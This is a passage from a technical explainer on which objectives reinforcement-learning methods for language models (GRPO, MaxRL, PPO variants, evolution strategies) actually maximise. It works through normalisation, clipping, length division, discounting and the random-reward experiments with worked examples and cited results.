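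new odds = starting odds × exp(1 / (β √(p(1 − p))))

where p is the success rate after the previous round. The exponential is always greater than 1, so every round ends above the starting rate. Mroueh calls this success amplification. With β = 1, a question that starts at 20% would reach 75% after one round and settle at about 68%. Without the division by the spread, the same penalty would hold it at 40%.

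Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and its average success rate on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. With β at 0.1, as it was here, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least e²⁰, or almost 500 million, which predicts near-perfect success on any question the model had a realistic chance of solving. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. On questions where the model's success rate started at zero, it barely changed, as the formula predicts. The experiment is good evidence for the direction of the change but little evidence about where training ends.

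### A new objective or new step sizes?

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead keep expected return as the objective and treat 1/s as a step size that adapts to each question. They argue that when a question's reward variance is small, the gradient changes more slowly as the parameters move, so larger steps are safe, and dividing by the standard deviation provides them. For a simplified model with exact gradients, they prove a better upper bound on training time than for REINFORCE, provided the average standard deviation stays below 0.4. A better bound doesn't guarantee faster training, so the experiments matter more.

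One experiment compared GRPO with an otherwise identical method that only subtracts the mean, using groups of 8. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the two methods had similar training accuracy for the first 100 steps. By step 300, GRPO led by about 3 percentage points on an easy set of questions and about 7 on a hard one, and the gap then narrowed. This effect is surprisingly large given how little the weights vary in groups of 8. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, the difference was within the variation between runs.

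Both interpretations describe the same update, and which is more useful depends on whether the questions interfere with each other. If the gradients of different questions are at right angles, rescaling each one changes how fast that question improves but not what training can achieve on the others. If the gradients conflict, training settles where the weighted gradients sum to zero, which is usually not where expected return is highest. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different questions were almost at right angles at the start of training and less so later. "Different step sizes" is therefore a fair description early on, and the change in objective matters more as training continues.

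They also propose a variant that removes the change in objective by drawing questions in proportion to their current standard deviation. A question with half the spread of another comes up half as often but gets twice the weight each time. These effects cancel, so the average update again follows the gradient of expected return. In the 7-billion-parameter runs on largely solved questions, this variant had a small lead, probably because it stops drawing questions the model always gets right.

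### Aiming for the logarithm

GRPO's objective seems to be a side effect of a normalisation step, but developers can also pick h deliberately. An older and simpler method leads to another one. In *rejection sampling*, the model writes several answers, a checker throws away the wrong ones, and training makes the remaining correct ones more likely. The average score of the correct answers estimates

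E[∇ log π | correct] = ∇p / p = ∇ log p

so the objective is close to h(p) = log p. Davis and Recht show that it is exactly log p if the model keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers. At a success rate of 1%, that takes 100 attempts per correct answer. On the log scale, going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 50% to 100%.

If the model instead writes a fixed number M of answers and skips the question when none is correct, the objective is

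h(p) = Σ (1/k) × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ], summed over k = 1 to M

The bracket is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The first term is p, and as M grows the sum approaches log p plus a constant.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same objective and argues for using it on purpose. Ordinary supervised training maximises the log-probability of correct answers, and expected return is the first term of the series for that logarithm. Its method, MaxRL, subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation. If one answer out of four is correct, it gets a weight of 3 and each wrong answer gets −1.

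With 8 answers and no baseline, a question with a 1% success rate gets a weight of 7.7, compared with 2.0 at 50% and 1.0 near 100%. This weight keeps falling as questions get easier, whereas GRPO's weight rises again once the success rate passes 50%.

On 1 million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than the leave-one-out method with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. On four mathematics benchmarks, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained with MaxRL matched or beat the same models trained with GRPO. MaxRL's advantage was larger when the models could attempt each problem repeatedly. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models.

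MaxRL also achieved a higher average success rate on a single attempt, which is expected return. So in a limited run, a method that maximises a different function can reach a higher expected return than methods that maximise expected return directly or nearly so. This can happen because expected return is almost flat where the success rate is close to zero, and extra weight on those questions helps training start to make progress.

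The same paper suggests that GRPO's extra weight on very easy questions may explain why its models lose variety, so that they gain less from repeated attempts. That can't be the whole explanation, because models also lost variety when trained with the leave-one-out method, which doesn't give very easy questions extra weight.

Davis and Recht point out that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives an objective close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). They also give a recipe for choosing weights that make the objective approximate any smooth h, with better approximations for larger groups.

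### Graded rewards

All of this depends on rewards being 0 or 1, because the success rate then determines the spread. With graded rewards, two policies can have the same mean reward but different spreads, so GRPO's weights are no longer a function of expected reward, and the average update generally isn't the gradient of any function.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse groups of two and very large groups. In groups of two, the better answer always gets a weight of +1 and the worse one −1, however much their rewards differ. GRPO then maximises how often an answer beats another answer from the same policy, which is a *pairwise preference*. In very large groups, the update for a question is the gradient of its expected reward, divided by the spread, so it still points in the direction that increases expected reward for that question.

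An approach can win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average. Suppose one approach to a task always earns 0.5, and a riskier one earns a reward of 1 on 40% of attempts and 0.4 on the rest, which averages 0.64. The safe approach wins 60% of comparisons with the risky one, so GRPO with groups of two shifts the policy towards the safe approach and lowers expected return, even with only one question. The leave-one-out method would shift it towards the risky approach.

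Graded rewards also remove the lower limit on the spread of a mixed group. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the reward for recommending an item is the share of up to 40 people who named it. If only one answer in a group of 8 scores above zero, it gets a weight of 2.65, whether one person named its item or all 40 did. One training run with these rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another, which used a different model and controlled the length of the lists, trained normally, so the extreme case doesn't have to dominate in practice.

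The clearest failure is in forecasting. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one. Models trained with PPO or the leave-one-out method were well calibrated, but those trained with GRPO were highly overconfident. Bereket and Leskovec traced the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

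Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a group of two answers gives it probabilities of 78% and 82%. If the event happens, the higher forecast earns 0.05 more. If it doesn't, the lower forecast earns 0.20 more. The second case is a quarter as likely but its gap is four times as large, so the two effects cancel and an honest forecast stays at 80%. GRPO divides each gap by the spread of the group's rewards, so the better answer gets a weight of +1 and the worse one −1 in both cases. The upward push is then as strong as the downward one but four times as common, so the forecasts drift towards 100%.

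This is the two-question problem again. The question has two versions, one where the event happened and one where it didn't, and their best answers differ. The model can't distinguish the two versions, so its answer is a compromise determined by the weights.

Rewards can also depend on the other answers in the group, for example when an answer earns a bonus for differing from the others. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that, with such a bonus, dividing by the group's spread moves the mix of answers at which training settles by up to 0.19. Trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the calculated values.

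### How far "GRPO maximises expected return" is true

With 0/1 rewards and groups of two or three answers, GRPO's average update is exactly the gradient of expected return multiplied by a constant, even though the arcsine result suggests a different objective. This is because the divisor is the same for every question. When a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, its standard deviation is always 0.5 for two answers and 0.47 for three, whether one or two of the three are correct. The two objectives start to differ with groups of four. Some implementations divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which also gives every question the same divisor and leaves the direction of the update essentially unchanged.

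With larger groups and the usual division, GRPO maximises an increasing function of each question's success rate. Its average update still raises expected return unless the gradients of different questions conflict strongly. For two questions with success rates of 1% and 50%, the update lowers expected return only if the cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is −1 for exact opposites, is below −0.74 in the large-group limit or below −0.99 with groups of 8. Such conflicts are most likely near a maximum of expected return, where the gradients of different questions cancel out. With graded rewards there is no comparable guarantee, as the forecasting example shows.

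None of these departures comes from the missing critic. The leave-one-out method doesn't divide by the spread, even though it also lacks a critic, and Mroueh notes that many PPO implementations normalise their advantages despite having one.

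## Which other parts of practical algorithms depart from expected return?

The average update also changes when training code reuses old answers, clips large changes, divides by answer length or discounts later rewards. PPO implementations can do all of these too, so the missing critic doesn't cause these departures. The evidence hardest to reconcile with the view that these methods raise expected return comes from experiments in which random rewards improved a model's maths scores.

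### Reusing old answers

Generating answers takes up much of the training time, so developers often sample one large batch and make several updates from it. The first update changes the policy, so later updates use answers from an older policy and the proof for REINFORCE no longer applies to them.

*Importance sampling* can correct for using answers generated by an older policy π_old. Multiplying the weight of each answer y by π(y)/π_old(y) restores the average under the current policy π. But this ratio is a product of one factor per token, so it can become extreme. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 at every token multiplies to about 21,000, and a few such answers would dominate the update.

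PPO and GRPO therefore correct each token separately, using the ratio

rₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The per-token version accounts for the token's changed probability, but not for changes in how often the model reaches that point or how well it continues afterwards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) presents this version as a rewriting of expected return, but the two have the same gradient only before the policy has moved.

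Suppose a model solves a two-step problem, getting the first step right with probability p and, if it does, the second with probability q. It earns 1 only if both are right, so J = pq. If it wrote the batch when p and q were both 0.5, and earlier updates have since raised p to 0.6, the slope of J with respect to q has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 because the model reaches the second step more often. The per-token correction still gives 0.5, whereas a correction for the whole answer would give 0.6.

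The error starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from the one that generated the answers. Wan and colleagues avoided it by training only on fresh samples. Some training systems keep generating answers during updates, so even the first update can use slightly old answers. Group Sequence Policy Optimization, one of the algorithms Lambert covers, uses a single ratio for the whole answer, but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. In the 1,000-token example, that gives 1.01 instead of 21,000, which is far less noisy but still not the exact correction.

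### Clipping

Per-token correction is reliable only while the ratios stay close to 1, so PPO clips them, and GRPO inherited this clipping. With the common clip range of 0.2, a token with a positive weight stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative weight stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Tokens whose updates would move the ratio back towards 1 still contribute.

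In the earlier example, the model answered a question correctly 20% of the time and the baseline was 0.2. If we treat the whole answer as one token and a few updates have raised the success rate to 25%, the ratio for a correct answer is now 1.25, so correct answers stop contributing. Wrong answers still push the success rate up, but the average update is 0.0375, a fifth of the true gradient of 0.1875.

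In this example, clipping only shortens the step. With many tokens, it can also change the step's direction, because it removes the contributions of some tokens and not others. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, whereas a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, since its limit would be 1.08. The developers of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, found that the upper limit held back unlikely tokens and reduced exploration, so they raised it. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes their finding.

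If the code makes only one update from each batch of fresh answers, every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect, as Sullivan and Koller (2026) note in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. Even with several updates per batch, clipping usually affects less than 1% of tokens in GRPO training, according to Chen and colleagues.

### Dividing by answer length

The original GRPO objective sums the contributions of an answer's tokens and divides by the number of tokens in that answer. Because this divisor varies with answer length, the objective departs from expected return.

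Suppose the average reward in a group is 0.5 and we don't divide by the spread. The model is partway through an answer and is equally likely to end it at a total of 100 or 1,000 tokens. The ending no longer affects the reward.

| Answer so far | Weight before division | After division, 100 tokens | After division, 1,000 tokens | Ending that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a fatal mistake | −0.5 | −0.005 | −0.0005 | Long |
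| Has already solved the problem | +0.5 | +0.005 | +0.0005 | Short |

The division makes training lengthen failed answers and shorten successful ones, though neither change increases the reward. Without it, both endings get the same weight in each row, and the average update favours neither.

The division also breaks the argument that a baseline drops out. That argument requires a number that doesn't depend on the action, but the baseline divided by the answer's length does. If L is the length and p is the success rate on the question, the average update is proportional to

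∇E[R/L] − p ∇E[1/L]

Because p changes during training, this is generally not the gradient of any function.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops both the division by the spread and the division by each answer's length. In their experiments, the change curbed the growth in the length of wrong answers. They also found the same length division in several open-source implementations of PPO.

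Many training libraries now use a different fix, from DAPO. They sum the loss over all the tokens in the group and divide by the group's total length, so all its answers have the same divisor. Sullivan and Koller call this the standard GRPO loss in common packages. It removes most of the distortion, but not all, because each answer's length still counts toward the total. If the other seven answers in the example have 500 tokens each, the long ending gets a penalty 20% smaller than the short one, instead of 90% smaller. Questions that need long answers may also count for less. A fixed divisor avoids both effects and only changes the size of the step.

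### Discounting later rewards

Outside language models, reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. A *discount* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, which reduces noise in long tasks. To follow the gradient of the discounted return, the update must also multiply the contribution of an action at step t by γᵗ. Almost all implementations leave this factor out. With γ = 0.99, the factor would shrink the contribution of the 500th action to less than 1% of its size, so the policy would hardly learn from later parts of an episode.

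Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that without this factor the average update need not be the gradient of any function. Their counterexample has the same structure as the two-step problem above. The reward comes one step after the first action, so the slope for p becomes γq, while the slope for q remains p.

If these were the slopes of some objective, its total change between two policies would be the same by every route. For example, suppose p and q both rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and γ is 0.9. Raising p first adds 0.108 and then 0.48, for a total of 0.588. Raising q first adds 0.12 and then 0.432, for a total of 0.552. The totals differ, so no function has these slopes. With γ = 1, both routes give 0.6, which is the change in pq.

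An update can still improve an objective without being its gradient, so Nota and Thomas also examine where training ends up. In another of their examples, one parameter controls the action in every state. Always taking the first action earns 1, then −2, then 100. Always taking the second earns −1, then 2, then −100. With a discount of 0, the update uses only immediate rewards, and the −2 outweighs the 1. Training therefore moves towards always taking the second action, for a return of −99 instead of 99. A discount of 0 is extreme, but they say similar examples exist for 0.99 when tasks are long enough.

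They reviewed eight algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, and all eight left out the factor. Only one of the eight papers mentioned this. All of these implementations train a value network, so the problem is at least as common with a critic as without one. They spelled out the theorem's limits in a revision in October 2026. It applies to the average update as the policy changes, and doesn't rule out that PPO's objective for one fixed batch has a gradient. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) suggests a more practical reading, in which the usual update is a biased approximation of the gradient of undiscounted return.

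Setting the discount to 1 avoids the problem. The missing factor γᵗ is then 1 at every step, so leaving it out changes nothing, and the average update is the gradient of undiscounted expected return. Language-model training usually uses a discount of 1, since the answer gets one score at the end and there is little reason to reduce that score for longer answers. The formulas in the earlier sections also use a discount of 1.

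### Random rewards that improved maths scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in mathematics. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When a coin toss decided whether each answer earned 1 or 0, training raised the score by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched incorrect labels raised it by 24.1.

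The effect depended heavily on the model. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Expected return can't explain the improvement. With coin-toss rewards, every policy has an expected return of 0.5, so the objective is completely flat. The reward is independent of the answer, so the average update splits into two factors:

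E[(R − b) ∇ log π(y)] = E[R − b] × E[∇ log π(y)] = 0

The second factor is always zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Dividing by the spread doesn't change this, because the spread is also random. In GRPO the weights also average zero, so dividing by length or multiplying by a token ratio still leaves the average update at zero, as long as each update uses answers that haven't already influenced the policy.

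Clipping, by contrast, treats positive and negative weights differently. Suppose a rare token's probability ratio has risen past the upper limit by chance. A positive weight no longer raises the token's probability, but a negative weight still lowers it. On average, the token therefore loses probability to other tokens, many of which were already likely. The lower limit has the opposite effect on tokens whose ratios have fallen below it. Shao and colleagues made eight updates from each batch, so the ratios could move away from 1.

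The researchers propose that clipping strengthens habits the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it had no way to run it. It was right about 61% of the time when it wrote code, and at most 35% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. When the researchers removed clipping, they found no reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the 2025 version of the paper, but named clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

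### Did clipping cause the improvement?

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same main settings and got a different result. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that, for a typical answer, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

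The experiments are better evidence than the calculation against clipping as the main cause, though individual runs varied a lot in both studies. The calculation is less convincing because, with random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero and largely cancels out over many updates, while even a small push in a constant direction adds up. A push one seventeenth the size of the random steps would catch up with them after about 300 updates.

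Clipping systematically affects how varied the answers are. In Chen and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible outputs, fell with clipping and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, even with random rewards. But accuracy sometimes improved whether entropy fell or rose, so lower entropy can't fully explain the gains.

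Random steps can also have systematic effects without any clipping. When the average gradient is zero, the steps have no preferred direction, but they still change the model's parameters, and its behaviour depends on those parameters nonlinearly. For a policy with two possible actions, Chen and colleagues calculate that small random updates lower the entropy on average if the likelier action has a probability below about 82%, and raise it otherwise.

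Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. They calculate the average damage as c(G − c)/G, where G is the number of answers in a group and c is the number that are correct. In a group of 16, this is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the same expression gives the total weight that *true* rewards would assign to the correct answers. On average, every model loses all of that weight, and a strong model loses less only because it had less to begin with. This may explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

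Others suspect that the model had already been trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites an experiment in which models were given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that on contaminated tests, when training changed a model's answer from wrong to right, the model also became much better at completing the text of that problem. Memorised answers probably account for part of the MATH-500 result.

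They can't account for all such results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its original training. One version started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards, because four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three gained more than 10.

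In another experiment, they trained two versions on exactly the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. So the result depends on the model being trained, not just on which answers happened to earn a reward. They also replaced the text of the maths questions with random tokens. Accuracy still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in some runs, but only if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without it, accuracy never rose above 23%.

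These results look more like a random walk that sometimes finds a better way of answering than a reliable method of improvement. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only learn to produce its answers more consistently. Some models improve by a similar amount without training. Giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B meaningless placeholder text as its prompt raised its score by 19.4%, according to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. Because a low starting score makes any improvement look larger, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores reported in a list of papers with official or standardised results. The random-reward study is first in that list.

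The test score rose while expected return stayed at 0.5, so training changed something it wasn't rewarding. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question, which seems right. The result undermines the use of a higher benchmark score as proof that a model learned from its reward, so a run with random rewards is a useful control. The experiments don't show that GRPO ignores rewards that do depend on the answer. PPO clips in the same way, and a perfect critic would predict 0.5 for every answer, so adding a critic would still leave the rise unexplained.

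### Which departures change the objective?

The table sorts the departures by their effect on the average update. For the division by the spread, it assumes 0/1 rewards. It leaves out the drift penalty because that penalty deliberately adds a term to the objective.

| Part of the algorithm | Effect on the average update | Also in PPO? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by each group's spread | Reweights the objective: some questions count more | Usually only over the whole batch | Leaving it out |
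| Old answers with per-token correction | Adds bias | Yes | One update per fresh batch |
| Clipping | Adds bias | Yes | One update per fresh batch |
| Division by each answer's length | Adds bias | In several implementations | A fixed divisor |
| Discount below 1, without the factor γᵗ | Adds bias | Yes | A discount of 1 |
| Critic's errors, when λ is below 1 | Adds bias | Only in methods with a critic | Setting λ to 1 |
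| Including an answer in its own group mean | Changes only the step size | No | A higher learning rate |
| Division by the whole batch's spread | Essentially changes only the step size | Yes | A different learning rate |

The group mean is a good substitute for a value function when groups are large enough. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically as good as an algorithm that knows the policy's true value function.

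## What do evolution strategies maximise?

Evolution strategies maximise expected return averaged over random changes to the model's parameters. When the changes are small, this average is close to the expected return of the unchanged model. Like GRPO, the method has no critic. It also needs no token probabilities or backpropagation, which computes a gradient by working backwards through the network.

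Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, set out the version that the language-model experiments below build on. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw N random vectors ε₁, …, ε_N. Each contains one number per parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Make N perturbed copies of the model, with parameters θ + σεᵢ. The constant σ sets the size of the perturbations.
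3. Let each copy do the task, and record its reward Rᵢ.
4. Change θ by the learning rate times (1/(Nσ)) Σ Rᵢεᵢ.

Perturbations with higher reward get more weight in the sum, so θ moves towards them. In the earlier one-logit example, z gives a success rate of 20%. Raising z by 0.1 gives 21.65%, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 18.45%. With σ = 0.1, these perturbations are ε = 1 and ε = −1, and the sum in step 4 is (0.2165 − 0.1845)/(2 × 0.1) = 0.16. This matches the gradient that REINFORCE estimates from sampled answers, but the calculation uses only the two success rates.

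### The objective and its gradient

The objective is

J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ + σε)]

where the average runs over the noise ε. Its gradient follows from the same rule as REINFORCE, with parameter vectors in place of answers. Write θ′ = θ + σε for the perturbed parameters and p(θ′) for their probability density, a normal distribution centred on θ. Moving θ shifts this distribution but doesn't change the expected return of any particular θ′, so

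∇J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ′) ∇ log p(θ′)]

For a normal distribution, ∇ log p(θ′) = (θ′ − θ)/σ² = ε/σ. Substituting this gives

∇J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ + σε) ε] / σ

Step 4 estimates this average from N samples. A copy's measured reward Rᵢ can replace its expected return because the two are equal on average. As before, subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because ε averages to zero.

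Salimans and colleagues explain why evolution strategies have less need for a critic in long tasks. The score of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so REINFORCE's variance grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length. Evolution strategies instead use the factor ε/σ, a single vector whose variance doesn't depend on the answer's length. Their noise does depend on the number of parameters, although Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more.

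For small σ, the objective is approximately

J_σ(θ) ≈ J(θ) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the second derivatives of J)

The second term vanishes as σ shrinks, leaving only expected return. At a peak the second derivatives are negative, so averaging lowers the peak, and lowers narrow peaks more than broad ones.

### A spike and a hill

For example, the expected return of a one-parameter model might have two bell-shaped peaks far apart. One is a spike of height 1 and width 0.1, and the other is a hill of height 0.6 and width 1, where width means standard deviation. Averaging over noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the height of a peak of width w by w/√(w² + σ²).

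| Noise σ | Smoothed height of the spike | Smoothed height of the hill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The spike and the top of the hill have equal J_σ at σ ≈ 0.135. At σ = 0.3, the top of the hill maximises J_σ even though the spike has the higher expected return. A developer who then used the model without noise would get a return of 0.6 instead of 1.

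Smoothing lowers the peaks more when there are more parameters. If both peaks have the same widths in 20 directions instead of one, each peak's height is multiplied by its reduction factor 20 times. At σ = 0.03, the spike then falls to 0.42 and the hill only to 0.59, whereas with one parameter the spike would still be at 0.96. A σ that looks tiny for each parameter can therefore smooth the objective a good deal.

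*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen et al., 2017) demonstrated this on small artificial problems. In one, the reward rises towards the centre but is zero in a hole at the centre itself. With σ = 0.16, training moved θ into the middle of the hole, because most of the perturbed copies landed in the high-reward area around it. With σ = 0.002, θ stopped at the edge of the hole, as it did under ordinary gradient ascent. So J_σ can be at its maximum when the unperturbed model gets no reward.

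They also tested networks with about 167,000 parameters that made a simulated humanoid walk. All the networks earned a reward of about 6,000 before the researchers added noise with σ = 0.02. Afterwards, those trained with evolution strategies kept significantly more of their reward than those trained with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO.

In *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020), Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues replied that the method converges to finite differences, which estimate a slope by changing the parameters slightly and measuring the result. They also argued that the distinctions Lehman and colleagues drew fade in high-dimensional problems. The formula for J_σ holds either way. How far J_σ is from J depends on how much the reward curves over the range of the perturbed copies, which researchers have to measure for each model and task.

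### Standardised and ranked rewards

Practical versions don't use the raw rewards in step 4. Many standardise them with GRPO's formula, (Rᵢ − R̄)/s, except that the mean R̄ and the standard deviation s are those of the whole population of N copies. Here Rᵢ is copy i's average over all the questions in the batch. If rᵢq is its reward on question q and there are Q questions, then

(1/s) Σᵢ Rᵢεᵢ = (1/(sQ)) Σ_q Σᵢ rᵢq εᵢ

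Standardising across the population gives every question the same factor 1/s, so it mainly rescales the step and doesn't reweight the questions as GRPO's division does. The rescaling isn't quite exact, because s is computed from the same rewards it divides.

When the copies earn almost the same reward, s is small, so dividing by it has the side effect of magnifying the remaining differences, including those due to luck. The steps don't get shorter as the gradient vanishes. Even so, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, got higher training rewards with standardisation than without it.

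Salimans and colleagues replaced raw rewards with their ranks. Suppose 799 copies of a game-playing network earn 10,000 points each and one earns a million. With raw rewards and the mean as a baseline, the lucky copy's weight is 799 times as large as any other copy's and has the opposite sign, so it largely determines the update. With ranks, the lucky copy gets the same weight whether it earns a million points or 10,001.

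If the reward changes linearly across the perturbed copies, using ranks instead of raw rewards leaves the average update direction unchanged. Otherwise it changes the objective, much as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does with graded rewards in groups of two. The update then favours perturbations that often beat the others, even if their average reward is lower.

### From Atari games to language models

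Salimans and colleagues trained networks on 51 Atari games and compared them with published results for A3C, which trains a critic. With about the same computation, evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28. They needed roughly 3 to 10 times as much game data to match A3C on most games, but used about two thirds less computation per episode because they didn't need backpropagation or a value network. They were also easy to run in parallel because the machines only had to exchange rewards and random seeds. With 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine.

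These networks had at most a few million parameters, and many researchers doubted that random perturbations could train anything much larger. In September 2025, a research team reported the first successful use of the method to train all the parameters of billion-parameter language models. The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that equals a target. The team used the same settings for every model from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, including a population of only 30 and σ = 0.001.

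Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across the models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO, using the same number of sampled answers. The smallest model reached 14.4% with evolution strategies but stayed at 0.3% with PPO and GRPO. Even when a model almost never succeeds, changing its parameters may produce a copy that succeeds more often.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to evolution strategies. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same implementation on two models with about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight combinations of model and task, usually by 3 or 4 points. On Countdown with the smaller model, GRPO reached 37.6% and evolution strategies 15.2%. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in GRPO implementations,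 settings or evaluation may explain the disagreement with earlier results.

Ba and colleagues trained three models on the maths problems in GSM8K, giving the two methods the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test questions that each model answered correctly on a single attempt, which estimates expected return.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
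|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.3 | 78.1 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 77.7 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 91.8 | 92.3 | 91.0 |

GRPO raised expected return more than evolution strategies did in all three cases. But when each model had 32 attempts per question, the models trained with evolution strategies solved slightly more questions than the GRPO models, which solved fewer than they had before training. GRPO concentrated probability on fewer kinds of answer, while evolution strategies mostly didn't.

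Generating and storing full-size noise is another obstacle for large models. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) replaces this noise with products of small matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the version with the smallest matrices draws 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that this version's average update is a linear transformation of the gradient of the smoothed objective, and that it equals the gradient exactly when the objective is quadratic. Under a locally linear model, using these products adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance at that matrix size. Given the same training time, their leave-one-out version of the method significantly improved results in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worsened them in none.

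### Similar accuracy, different parameters

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, April 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, trained separately on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 steps, evolution strategies were ahead on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points; after 100 steps, they were ahead on three.

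Training on Countdown moved the parameters a distance of 87 with evolution strategies and 1.0 with GRPO, in almost perpendicular directions. Yet models on the straight line between the two solutions were about as accurate as the solutions themselves.

Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. In a direction that doesn't affect the reward, the standardised weights are noise, and each step moves a parameter by a random amount with variance α²/N, where α is the learning rate and includes the factor 1/σ. Over T steps and d parameters, the expected squared distance is α²Td/N. With their settings of α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and d of about 4 billion, this is 7,500, so the distance should be about 87, which is almost exactly what they measured.

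This doesn't contradict the derivation of the gradient, which concerns the average update. According to a formula in the same paper, when the reward is locally linear, less than one hundred-millionth of a step's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest is noise, and training works because most of that noise hardly affects the reward.

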